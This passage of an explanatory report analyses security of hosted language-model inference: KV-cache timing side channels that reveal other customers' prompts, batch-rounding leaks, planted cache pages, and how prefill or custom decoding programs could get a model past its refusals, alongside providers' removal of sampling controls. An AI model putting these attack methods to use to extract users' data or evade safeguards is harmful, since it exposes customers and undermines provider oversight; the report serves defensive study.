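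The team examined 17 providers in September and October 2024. It detected caching at eight and sharing across all customers at seven: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this sharing affected only an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models shared caches only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation stated.

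The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. To their knowledge, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

The audit showed that an outsider could test for a text they already had in mind. Reconstructing an unknown prompt is much harder, and the team couldn't do it. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and sending a guess adds it to the cache, which spoils later measurements. They also doubted that an earlier simulated attack was a practical threat, partly because it ran without network delays. That reason doesn't apply to a decoding program, which would also run without network delays. But the simulated attack also needed more than 200 measurements per token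 and a way to clear the cache.

Some services reported their own processing times, so the audit roughly shows how much network delay matters. For the four models with both server and client timings, Gu and colleagues calculated average precision, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Using server times instead of client times changed it from 0.77 to 0.79, 0.71 to 0.70, 0.78 to 0.79 and 0.79 to 0.86. Network delay evidently wasn't the main source of noise for these very long prompts. It probably matters more for short prompts, where less time is saved.

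### Later measurements

Other customers' traffic can partly hide the timing signal. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured the gap between cached and uncached response times relative to their spread. This ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two simulated users joined a live server, and adding more users made no clear further difference. Abu Bakar doesn't claim that heavy traffic makes a server safe.

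*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows that when a request uses cached text, the requests queued behind it also finish earlier. Sun and Xiao measured how well an attacker could tell whether a text was cached, using an "advantage" score from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty). For a 1,024-token text on one server at a quarter to half of its capacity, the timing of the cached request gave an advantage of at most 0.19, while the timing of the other requests gave at least 0.98.

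Large services may be much less exposed. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao tested whether one of their requests to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could reveal whether another was long or short. They did no detectably better than guessing at any of the three companies. A likely reason is that a service with many machines seldom puts two particular requests in the same queue. Pie has only one inference backend so far, so it is more like the laboratory server.

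Batches can also leak information through the model's output. Engines often round numbers to save time and memory, and some choose one rounding scale for the whole batch, so one customer's text slightly changes another's probabilities. In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered 99.6% to 100% of tokens this way, using only the logprob of the most likely token. Choosing a separate scale for each token removes the leak, and many engines already do this. A provider should check this setting before it lets programs read hundreds of probabilities at every step.

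Someone watching the network traffic can also learn about users' queries, even without an account. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on speculative decoding that identified users' queries with over 90% accuracy, because packet sizes revealed how many guessed tokens the model had accepted. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) found that sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk from a related attack. A decoding program that returns only a finished result would also reveal less to such an observer.

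### Sharing on purpose

Gim and colleagues don't describe any check on who may import a named cache page in Pie. Symphony goes further by giving its cache files access rights, although Gim and Zhong describe the rules only briefly.

Importing a page doesn't show a program the text behind it. But the model then continues as if it had read that text, so its answers can give the contents away. Permission to use a page should therefore count as permission to read it. Several other operations need rules as well:

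| Operation | Rule it needs | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Import a page | The owner has approved this customer | The model reveals the owner's text |
| Export under a name | Each customer has a separate set of names | A program loads planted text under a name it trusts |
| Change or mask a page | Only the owner can, and others work on a copy | Another program's instructions change or vanish while it runs |
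| Lock a file | The lock expires | Other programs wait indefinitely |
| Free a page | Nobody still uses it, and the system clears it | Another program loses its text, or a new one finds leftovers |

The system should also give the same reply whether a page is missing or forbidden. Otherwise, a program could detect which page names exist, and a name such as "merger-contract" reveals information even if the page can't be read.

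Permissions also have to carry over when a Symphony program cuts tokens out of one cache file and merges them into another. A token's cached numbers depend on everything before it, so the numbers for a harmless question that originally followed a medical record may still contain information from the record. An extracted piece should keep the restrictions of everything that came before it, and a merged file should keep the restrictions of all its sources.

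### When one customer's demand ends another's work

Pie gives each program its own view of the cache, so one program can't directly overwrite another's pages. But because Pie ends the newest programs when memory runs out, a customer who starts early and holds on to memory can repeatedly make later customers lose their work, intentionally or not.

If Pie ends an agent's program early, running it again can repeat actions as well as waste time. Suppose a program orders a replacement part and Pie ends the program before it records the order. When the customer runs the program again, it may order a second part. Programs that act on the outside world need a record of their actions that remains after they end.

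A safety check is also at risk if it runs as an ordinary program, as the sample watermarking and output validation programs in Pie do. If the check starts last, it will be among the first programs stopped when memory is short. A provider should reserve memory for its own checks and withhold a program's output if the check on it has stopped.

Scheduling raises a similar problem. A program in Pie can give its queues of calls different priorities, and when a batch is too large, the scheduler drops the lowest-priority calls first. Gim and colleagues don't describe a limit on the priorities a customer can set. The provider should let customers rank only their own calls and decide for itself how to divide the GPU between customers.

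Symphony can also free memory without ending a program. While a program waits for an outside service, Symphony moves the program's cache from the GPU to the computer's ordinary memory and brings it back afterwards. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the cache for a 3,000-token document takes up about 393 megabytes, which would take roughly 16 milliseconds to move at 25 gigabytes per second. This delay is much less disruptive than ending the program, but the method doesn't help when every program is busy.

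### What separation costs

Separate caches for each organisation are the best-established remedy. vLLM can mix a secret value, called a salt, into its index of cached text, so that identical texts with different salts never match. Separate caches slow the server more when customers have more text in common. In the *Isonomy* tests, they kept 94.5% of the throughput of full sharing when customers mostly continued their own conversations, and 80.2% when many of them used the same documents. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that isolation raised the typical wait for a first token by about 45% with a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load.

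A provider could keep every customer's cache separate by default and still get some of the benefit of sharing by publishing common material, such as public documentation, as read-only pages. Pie and Symphony suit this arrangement well because their programs already specify what to reuse.

An organisation can be too large a unit, since a reseller may serve thousands of unrelated people through one account. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao recommend that whoever knows the real boundaries between users, such as the reseller, pass them to the engine. Each finer division further reduces reuse.

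Another approach keeps the shared cache but delays fast answers so they look uncached. The *Isonomy* system reduced the attacker's advantage from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07 and kept 98.4% of the throughput in one test, because the GPU still skipped the repeated work. Both *Isonomy* and *Mirage* assume the attacker is a client who sees only what the gateway releases. A decoding program gets its results before they reach the gateway, so the provider would have to delay them inside the server. These delays would remove some of the speed customers wanted from a program.

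There is also a mathematical limit on how much customers can gain from hidden sharing. Sun and Xiao prove that, under certain conditions, a customer's average benefit from a text that $k$ other accounts have sent is at most

$$R \, k \, \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest advantage the system allows an attacker and $R$ is the range of possible benefits. If waits range from zero to two seconds, five other accounts have sent the text and the advantage is at most 0.01, sharing can save the customer 0.1 seconds on average. With no leak at all, the customer saves nothing, though the provider may still save computation. A customer who can notice that sharing helps has, by noticing it, learned something about the others.

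Coarser clocks are easy to add but give weak protection. A program that can't read a precise clock could still send messages to a computer that has one. Rounding the time doesn't remove the signal, because a small difference sometimes moves an event from one tick to the next. Random delays have to be very large. On an idle server, Sun and Xiao needed average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response to reduce the advantage to 0.1, which would ruin most interactive uses.

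Quotas mainly address contention, and they can leak a little information. If the provider lends a customer spare memory and then takes it back, that customer learns that someone else has become busy. Fixed shares avoid this but leave unused memory idle. The leak seems acceptable for most customers because it reveals their activity but not their text.

Dedicated machines remove all these leaks between organisations, including ones not yet discovered. They are expensive for customers with light or irregular traffic, because a customer who uses a tenth of a GPU's capacity would pay for all of it, and each machine needs its own copy of the model. For a leading model that runs across many GPUs, only a customer with heavy traffic or very sensitive data could justify the cost. The customer's own users would still share the machine.

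## What providers allow today, and the arguments for allowing more

The main providers of closed models don't let customers run custom decoding programs, and in 2026 they also withdrew several less powerful controls. On the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, customers mostly can't set the temperature or write the opening of an answer. They can still specify a format for the answer, which the provider's sampler enforces.

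### What the APIs accept

Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 already rejected non-default values of temperature, top-p and top-k, and Anthropic's smallest models began doing so in October. Anthropic warns in its release notes that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can break on Haiku 5.5, because those three settings and prefill can each return an error. Several recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5, also reject forced tool use, a setting that makes the model call a tool, such as a search function, instead of replying in text. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists this among the changes that can break existing software.

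GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, accepts no custom temperature or top-p and returns no logprobs, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The rest of the family allows these features only when reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, is "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. A customer who wants logprobs therefore has to choose a less capable model than Astra and turn off its reasoning.

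OpenAI is vaguer about logit bias, warning in its developer reference that support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. According to the third-party list *openai chat completions*, the reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5.2 return an error if a request includes a logit bias.

Google (2026) deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on July 21, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Both models ignore these settings, and later generations will return an error. Requests that end with text attributed to the model already return an error, which rules out prefill. Google says that these rules apply to all future Gemini models, so they should cover Gemini 4 Argon, which came out on October 13. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that the model also returns an error for custom repetition penalties. Google Cloud's *Generate content with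 the Gemini API* still lists logprobs for up to 20 candidate tokens, but it is a general reference and individual models may differ.

| Model | Rejected or ignored | Ways to set the format |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Non-default temperature, top-p and top-k; prefill; forced tool use | Structured outputs, strict tool use |
| GPT-6 Astra | Custom temperature and top-p; logprobs | Structured Outputs |
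| GPT-6 Luna | The same as Astra, unless reasoning is off | Structured Outputs, Decisions API |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Temperature, top-p and top-k; prefill | Structured outputs |

Ignoring a setting can cause more trouble than returning an error. If a provider ignores a temperature of zero, the customer's software keeps running, and its developer may not notice that the answers have become more varied.

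Some older models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, still accept the old settings, but providers are retiring or restricting others. OpenAI gave October 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In September, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users.

### Stated reasons and guesses

One of Anthropic's restrictions limits how customers can reuse Claude's reasoning. Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers, and the API returns that reasoning to the customer as an encrypted "thinking block". In a longer conversation, the customer's software sends the block back with each new message so that Claude keeps its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that the system prompt, tools and messages before the block are the same as when Claude produced it. If they aren't, the API returns an error, or drops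 the block if the customer has chosen that option.

Anthropic's stated reason is that edits to the earlier conversation could make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning, which is valuable for training a rival model (distillation). Anthropic says distillers often work on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts. It also says the resulting models can gain abilities they would otherwise lack, but not Anthropic's safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks.

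Anthropic introduced the check gradually. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a thinking block also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. This makes it harder for distillers to continue from a new account after a ban, and it protects private information in the reasoning if a transcript leaks.

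Restricting edits also burdens honest customers, because many agents shorten long conversations by summarising the older messages, which counts as an edit. Anthropic now offers its own summarising feature, which can leave recent messages unchanged, and a way to add or remove tools without rewriting the history. A customer who drops the blocks instead may pay for many more output tokens.

Google's models use a similar mechanism, but Google gives a different reason for it. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* tells customers to return encrypted "thought signatures" exactly as received so that the model maintains its reasoning capabilities. That reason concerns quality, so the form of a restriction is weak evidence of the motive behind it.

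Google's reasons for dropping temperature also concern quality. The same guide warns that values below 1.0 may cause looping or worse results, particularly on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* says the model manages its own sampling. Google gives no reason in its notice about prefill, nor does OpenAI in its notices about temperature and logprobs, or Anthropic in its notices about prefill and forced tool use.

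Safety may have been part of the motive, as some developers assume, but reasoning is another possible explanation. A prefilled opening or a forced tool call fixes how the answer begins, which fits poorly with a model that is supposed to reason first. Anthropic removed forced tool use from Opus 5.5 in the same release that made reasoning impossible to turn off, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. According to its reference, Google Cloud also lets customers switch off adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, and sexually explicit and dangerous content. A company that was removing every control that might reduce safety would probably have removed that option first.

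Removing prefill affects safety whatever the motive, because it stops customers from writing a harmful opening for the model's response. Anthropic's own tests found that some recent models resist prefill less well than others.

### Declaring a format

Structured outputs are constrained decoding sold as a product, usually with a JSON template. Anthropic's strict tool use applies the same constraint to what the model passes to a tool. Google also offers a classification mode, in which the answer must come from the customer's list of values. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* explains that customers can combine structured outputs with Google's search tool, so an application can fetch live information and receive it in a fixed format.

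Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, documents a more flexible option in which GPT-5 can call a tool whose input must follow a grammar written by the customer. In Microsoft's example, the customer asks for the area of a circle whose radius is the number of r's in "strawberry". The grammar requires a question on the first line and an answer ending in an exclamation mark on the second. It constrains only the format, so it would accept "It is 12!" even though the correct area is about 28.3.

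OpenAI's Decisions API is narrower and faster. It became generally available on October 22 with GPT-6 Luna, takes up to 400 questions about text or images in one request, and returns typed answers, such as a category or a number. OpenAI says it is ten times as fast as its standard API. The shop that wanted labels for a thousand product reviews could get them in three requests and calculate the percentage itself, without a decoding program.

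Google has also replaced prefill as a way to continue an answer that was cut off. When an answer from a Gemini 4 model reaches the length limit for a single request, the API returns an opaque token, a string the customer can't read. The customer resends the original request with the token, and the model continues the answer. Google Cloud tells customers not to add the partial answer themselves. Customers can get more of the answer this way, but they can't rewrite the part the model has already written.

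### What a declared format still exposes

A template can contain fixed text, such as field names, so the customer still writes small parts of the answer. It can also leave no room for a refusal, as in the earlier postal address example, but a provider can deal with this by reporting refusals outside the template. OpenAI's reference page lists a field for refusals, separate from the answer's ordinary text. When Anthropic's safety classifiers decline a request, the API gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping and names the policy area.

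Formats also reveal some information about the model's probabilities. If a template allows only "yes" and "no", the share of "yes" across repeated requests shows which answer the model is more likely to give, though collecting distillation data this way is expensive.

A careless format can mislead the customer who wrote it. Suppose a clinic's template has a field for whether a patient smokes and permits only "yes" or "no". If the record doesn't mention smoking, the model has to pick one anyway, and the result looks as definite as any other. The developer can fix this by adding "not stated" to the list, but has to think of it first.

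### What more control would add

Structured outputs already meet most of the need for reliable formats, but they don't cover rules that require calculation. For example, a grammar can require an invoice to include a total, but it can't generally check that the total equals the sum of the items. A decoding program could calculate the sum and insert it. The customer's own software could also correct the total after the answer arrives, with no risk to the provider.

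If the software can detect a bad answer but not repair it, it can request another. When a share $p$ of answers pass the check, this takes $1/p$ attempts on average, or about 1.1 if 90% pass and 5 if 20% pass. A decoding program that catches errors as they happen is therefore most useful for rules that the model usually breaks.

Confidence scores are harder to replace. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described using logprobs to judge answers based on retrieved documents. The developer had to give them up when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and asked whether anyone had another method.

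Bringing logprobs back would only partly help, because a reasoning model has often settled on its answer before it writes the first visible token. Write $x$ for the request, $r$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the answer. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

where the sum covers every line of reasoning the model might produce. The logprobs from one request show only $P(a \mid x, r)$ for the reasoning that happened to occur. Suppose the model concludes in 60% of runs that a contract has expired and in the rest that it hasn't, and then states its conclusion with a probability of 0.99. The logprob suggests 99% confidence, yet the model would give that answer only about 60% of the time. The customer can discover this by asking repeatedly and counting, and 100 requests would give the share to within about ten percentage points.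 A decoding program could do the counting more cheaply by running many lines of reasoning from one cached prompt.

Researchers, by contrast, need to study the closed model itself. Open models are good enough for testing general methods, but they can't show how GPT-6 Astra behaves. Qi and colleagues found that changing the sampling settings sharply raised the rate of harmful answers from Llama 2, and a researcher limited to the default settings would have missed this. Such a weakness matters less in practice if no customer can change the settings, but it would matter again if the provider restored access to them or the model's parameters leaked. The provider should therefore at least let outside evaluators test for it.

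Lower latency was the original argument for systems like Pie, and providers now offer other ways to achieve it. Anthropic's message threads keep a conversation on the server, so each request sends only what is new. OpenAI lets a model keep working while the customer's software runs a tool, which resembles one of the optimisations in Pie's agent test. OpenAI's customers can also mark the exact end of the text they want cached, and pay 2.5 times the normal input price to write a cache that lasts 12 hours. These caching options partly address Gim and Zhong's complaint that developers can't tell the server which results to keep.

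Providers also sell faster generation. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second for twice the price. A faster mode doesn't save computation the way Pie's programs did, by fitting their cache to the task.

The same companies already run code for their customers. OpenAI hosts sandboxes for agents, and Anthropic's server can run a workflow, a program that an agent writes to coordinate many other agents. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe sandboxes for untrusted shell commands and a training service that accepts a customer's Python code for scoring answers. As the companies describe them, these programs work with the model's text but don't choose its tokens. Security problems evidently don't keep providers from running customers' code, at least outside the decoding loop.

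### Developers' complaints

The most thorough complaint is *About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a paying customer's post on Google's developer forum. It lists uses that depend on temperature or prefill, including marketing copy, game dialogue, interactive fiction and continuing a text from an exact point. Some tools for people with disabilities also use prefill to keep answers compatible with screen readers. The customer accepts that Google may have had legitimate safety goals but asks for several months' notice before such changes.

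The post is right that structured outputs are a poor substitute for prefill when the task is to continue a story mid-sentence. Its argument that code generation needs a temperature of zero for reproducible results is weaker. Google Cloud's reference says that answers can vary slightly even at zero, and a fixed seed doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Customers lost a useful way to reduce variation, but they never had exact reproducibility.

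The poster also claims that Gemini is now the only major API without control over sampling, and wrongly lists Claude Opus 4.8 as offering full control in a comparison table. Opus 4.8 rejects non-default sampling values, so a developer who switched to it for sampling control would have met the same restriction. One person replied that they had begun moving to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that still accepts temperature and top-p. People who have lost a feature are more likely to post than people who never used it, so we can't tell from the thread how common such moves are.

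OpenAI's customers complain about unclear rules as well as lost features. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several models with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token, but asking GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives caused a general server error. Developers couldn't tell from the error whether OpenAI had forbidden the request or the software had failed. One of them later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got an error from GPT-5.4 mini. Another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, includes a complaint that a temperature setting accepted by GPT-5.4 can fail on GPT-5.5. OpenAI could fix these problems with better documentation, without giving customers more control.

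### The argument from open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose every token, read every logit and leave out any watermark. One argument for allowing more is that a hosted service offering the same freedom therefore adds little risk.

This argument is mostly right for companies that host open-weight models. The parameters are already public, and someone determined to get harmful answers can fine-tune away the model's refusals at home, which goes further than a decoding program allows. A host can also keep logs, run probes and ban accounts, none of which happens when people run the model on their own machines.

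Hosting does make misuse easier for people without the hardware. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so the weights alone need at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and the cache needs more memory. A host lets a customer use such a model for the price of the tokens. People can instead rent the GPUs by the hour, but they have to set up the model themselves and pay for idle time. Hosting therefore helps people with little money or skill, but makes only a small difference to an organised group.

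The argument also leaves out the risks that hosting creates. Someone who runs a model at home can't break out of a sandbox and reach another customer's data, or use up memory that other customers need. A company that hosts open models would need the same sandboxes and quotas as any other provider if it let customers run decoding programs.

The argument is much weaker for the leading closed models. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind them, so full control over an open-weight model doesn't replace control over a leading closed one. The added risk comes from harmful tasks that only the closed model can do well, because a decoding program could help a customer get past the model's refusals on those tasks.

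Hosting also adds scale and speed. A customer could run many decoding programs at once on hardware that few organisations could buy, and OpenAI's Ultrafast mode ran GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times the standard speed. Both matter for misuse such as searching large amounts of software for security flaws. Quotas help, but a quota that meets the needs of a large, legitimate business gives the same capacity to anyone who takes over its account.

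Restricting closed models may push some people towards open ones, whose use nobody monitors. The restriction still hinders somebody planning serious harm, who has to switch to a less capable model, but it has no safety benefit when it stops an honest developer from setting the temperature. This is a good reason for providers to judge each control separately, since temperature gives a customer much less power than choosing every token does.

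Providers could also allow more control over a closed model once open-weight models match it on the most dangerous tasks, because the extra control would then add little to what people can already do. They could still limit visible probabilities if they wanted to hinder copying. A comparison of general ability wouldn't be enough, because a closed model might keep its lead in one dangerous field after losing it elsewhere. In practice, providers tend to retire older models and keep the newest ones restricted, so customers rarely get this extra control.

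### Access for verified customers

Providers already give some customers more freedom in cybersecurity and biology after checking who they are. In both fields, the same knowledge can be used for defence or attack.

| Programme | Who can use it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | General-purpose models for work such as finding flaws and checking fixes |
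| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Defenders with separate approval | Specially trained models for authorised attacks on systems |
| OpenAI's Rosalind Research | Organisations approved for internal life-science research | GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biology |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Verified organisations | Claude models with default limits on dual-use security work lifted |
| Google's Fairwind Program | Organisations on an allowlist | Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive |

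The companies' announcements of these programmes don't mention control over decoding. Anthropic seems to treat access to models with fewer safeguards separately from control over decoding. Only verified organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.2, but they still can't edit the conversation before a thinking block.

The separation makes sense because a security programme relaxes the rules in one field, while control over decoding weakens refusals in every field at once. Anthropic, for example, can let a verified security company ask about software flaws while a separate classifier still blocks dangerous biology. Proof that a company does honest security work is therefore weak evidence that it should have control over decoding. The provider could keep the permission narrow by running its classifiers outside the customer's program and relaxing only those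 for the approved field.

The Gemini post proposes three tiers of access. Free users would get a limited range of temperatures and no prefill, verified or paying developers would get the full range and monitored prefill, and companies with contracts would get full control. Payment alone would be a weak test, given that Anthropic has reported distillers using thousands of fake accounts. Checking an organisation's identity is harder to evade, though anyone who steals its API key gets the same access. Anthropic's beta feature for accepting requests only from listed network addresses would make a stolen key less useful, and a provider could require it for the highest tier.

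Providers can also grade access by account age, as Anthropic has already done with its check on thinking blocks. On four models, it exempted older accounts, which spared established customers an abrupt change. But age is only a rough sign of good faith, because a distiller can open accounts and wait. Anthropic dropped the exemption on its two strongest models.

A provider could also grant permission to read probabilities separately from permission to choose tokens, because the two carry different risks. A researcher measuring confidence needs some probabilities but can leave the choice of tokens to the provider's sampler. Seeing probabilities makes it easier to distill the model, but it doesn't let the researcher force the model past a refusal. A novelist who wants to continue a story from an exact sentence needs prefill but no probabilities, and the provider can check the opening before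 the model continues it. Only a customer with an unusual decoding method needs both permissions, and the provider could reserve its strictest checks for that smaller group.
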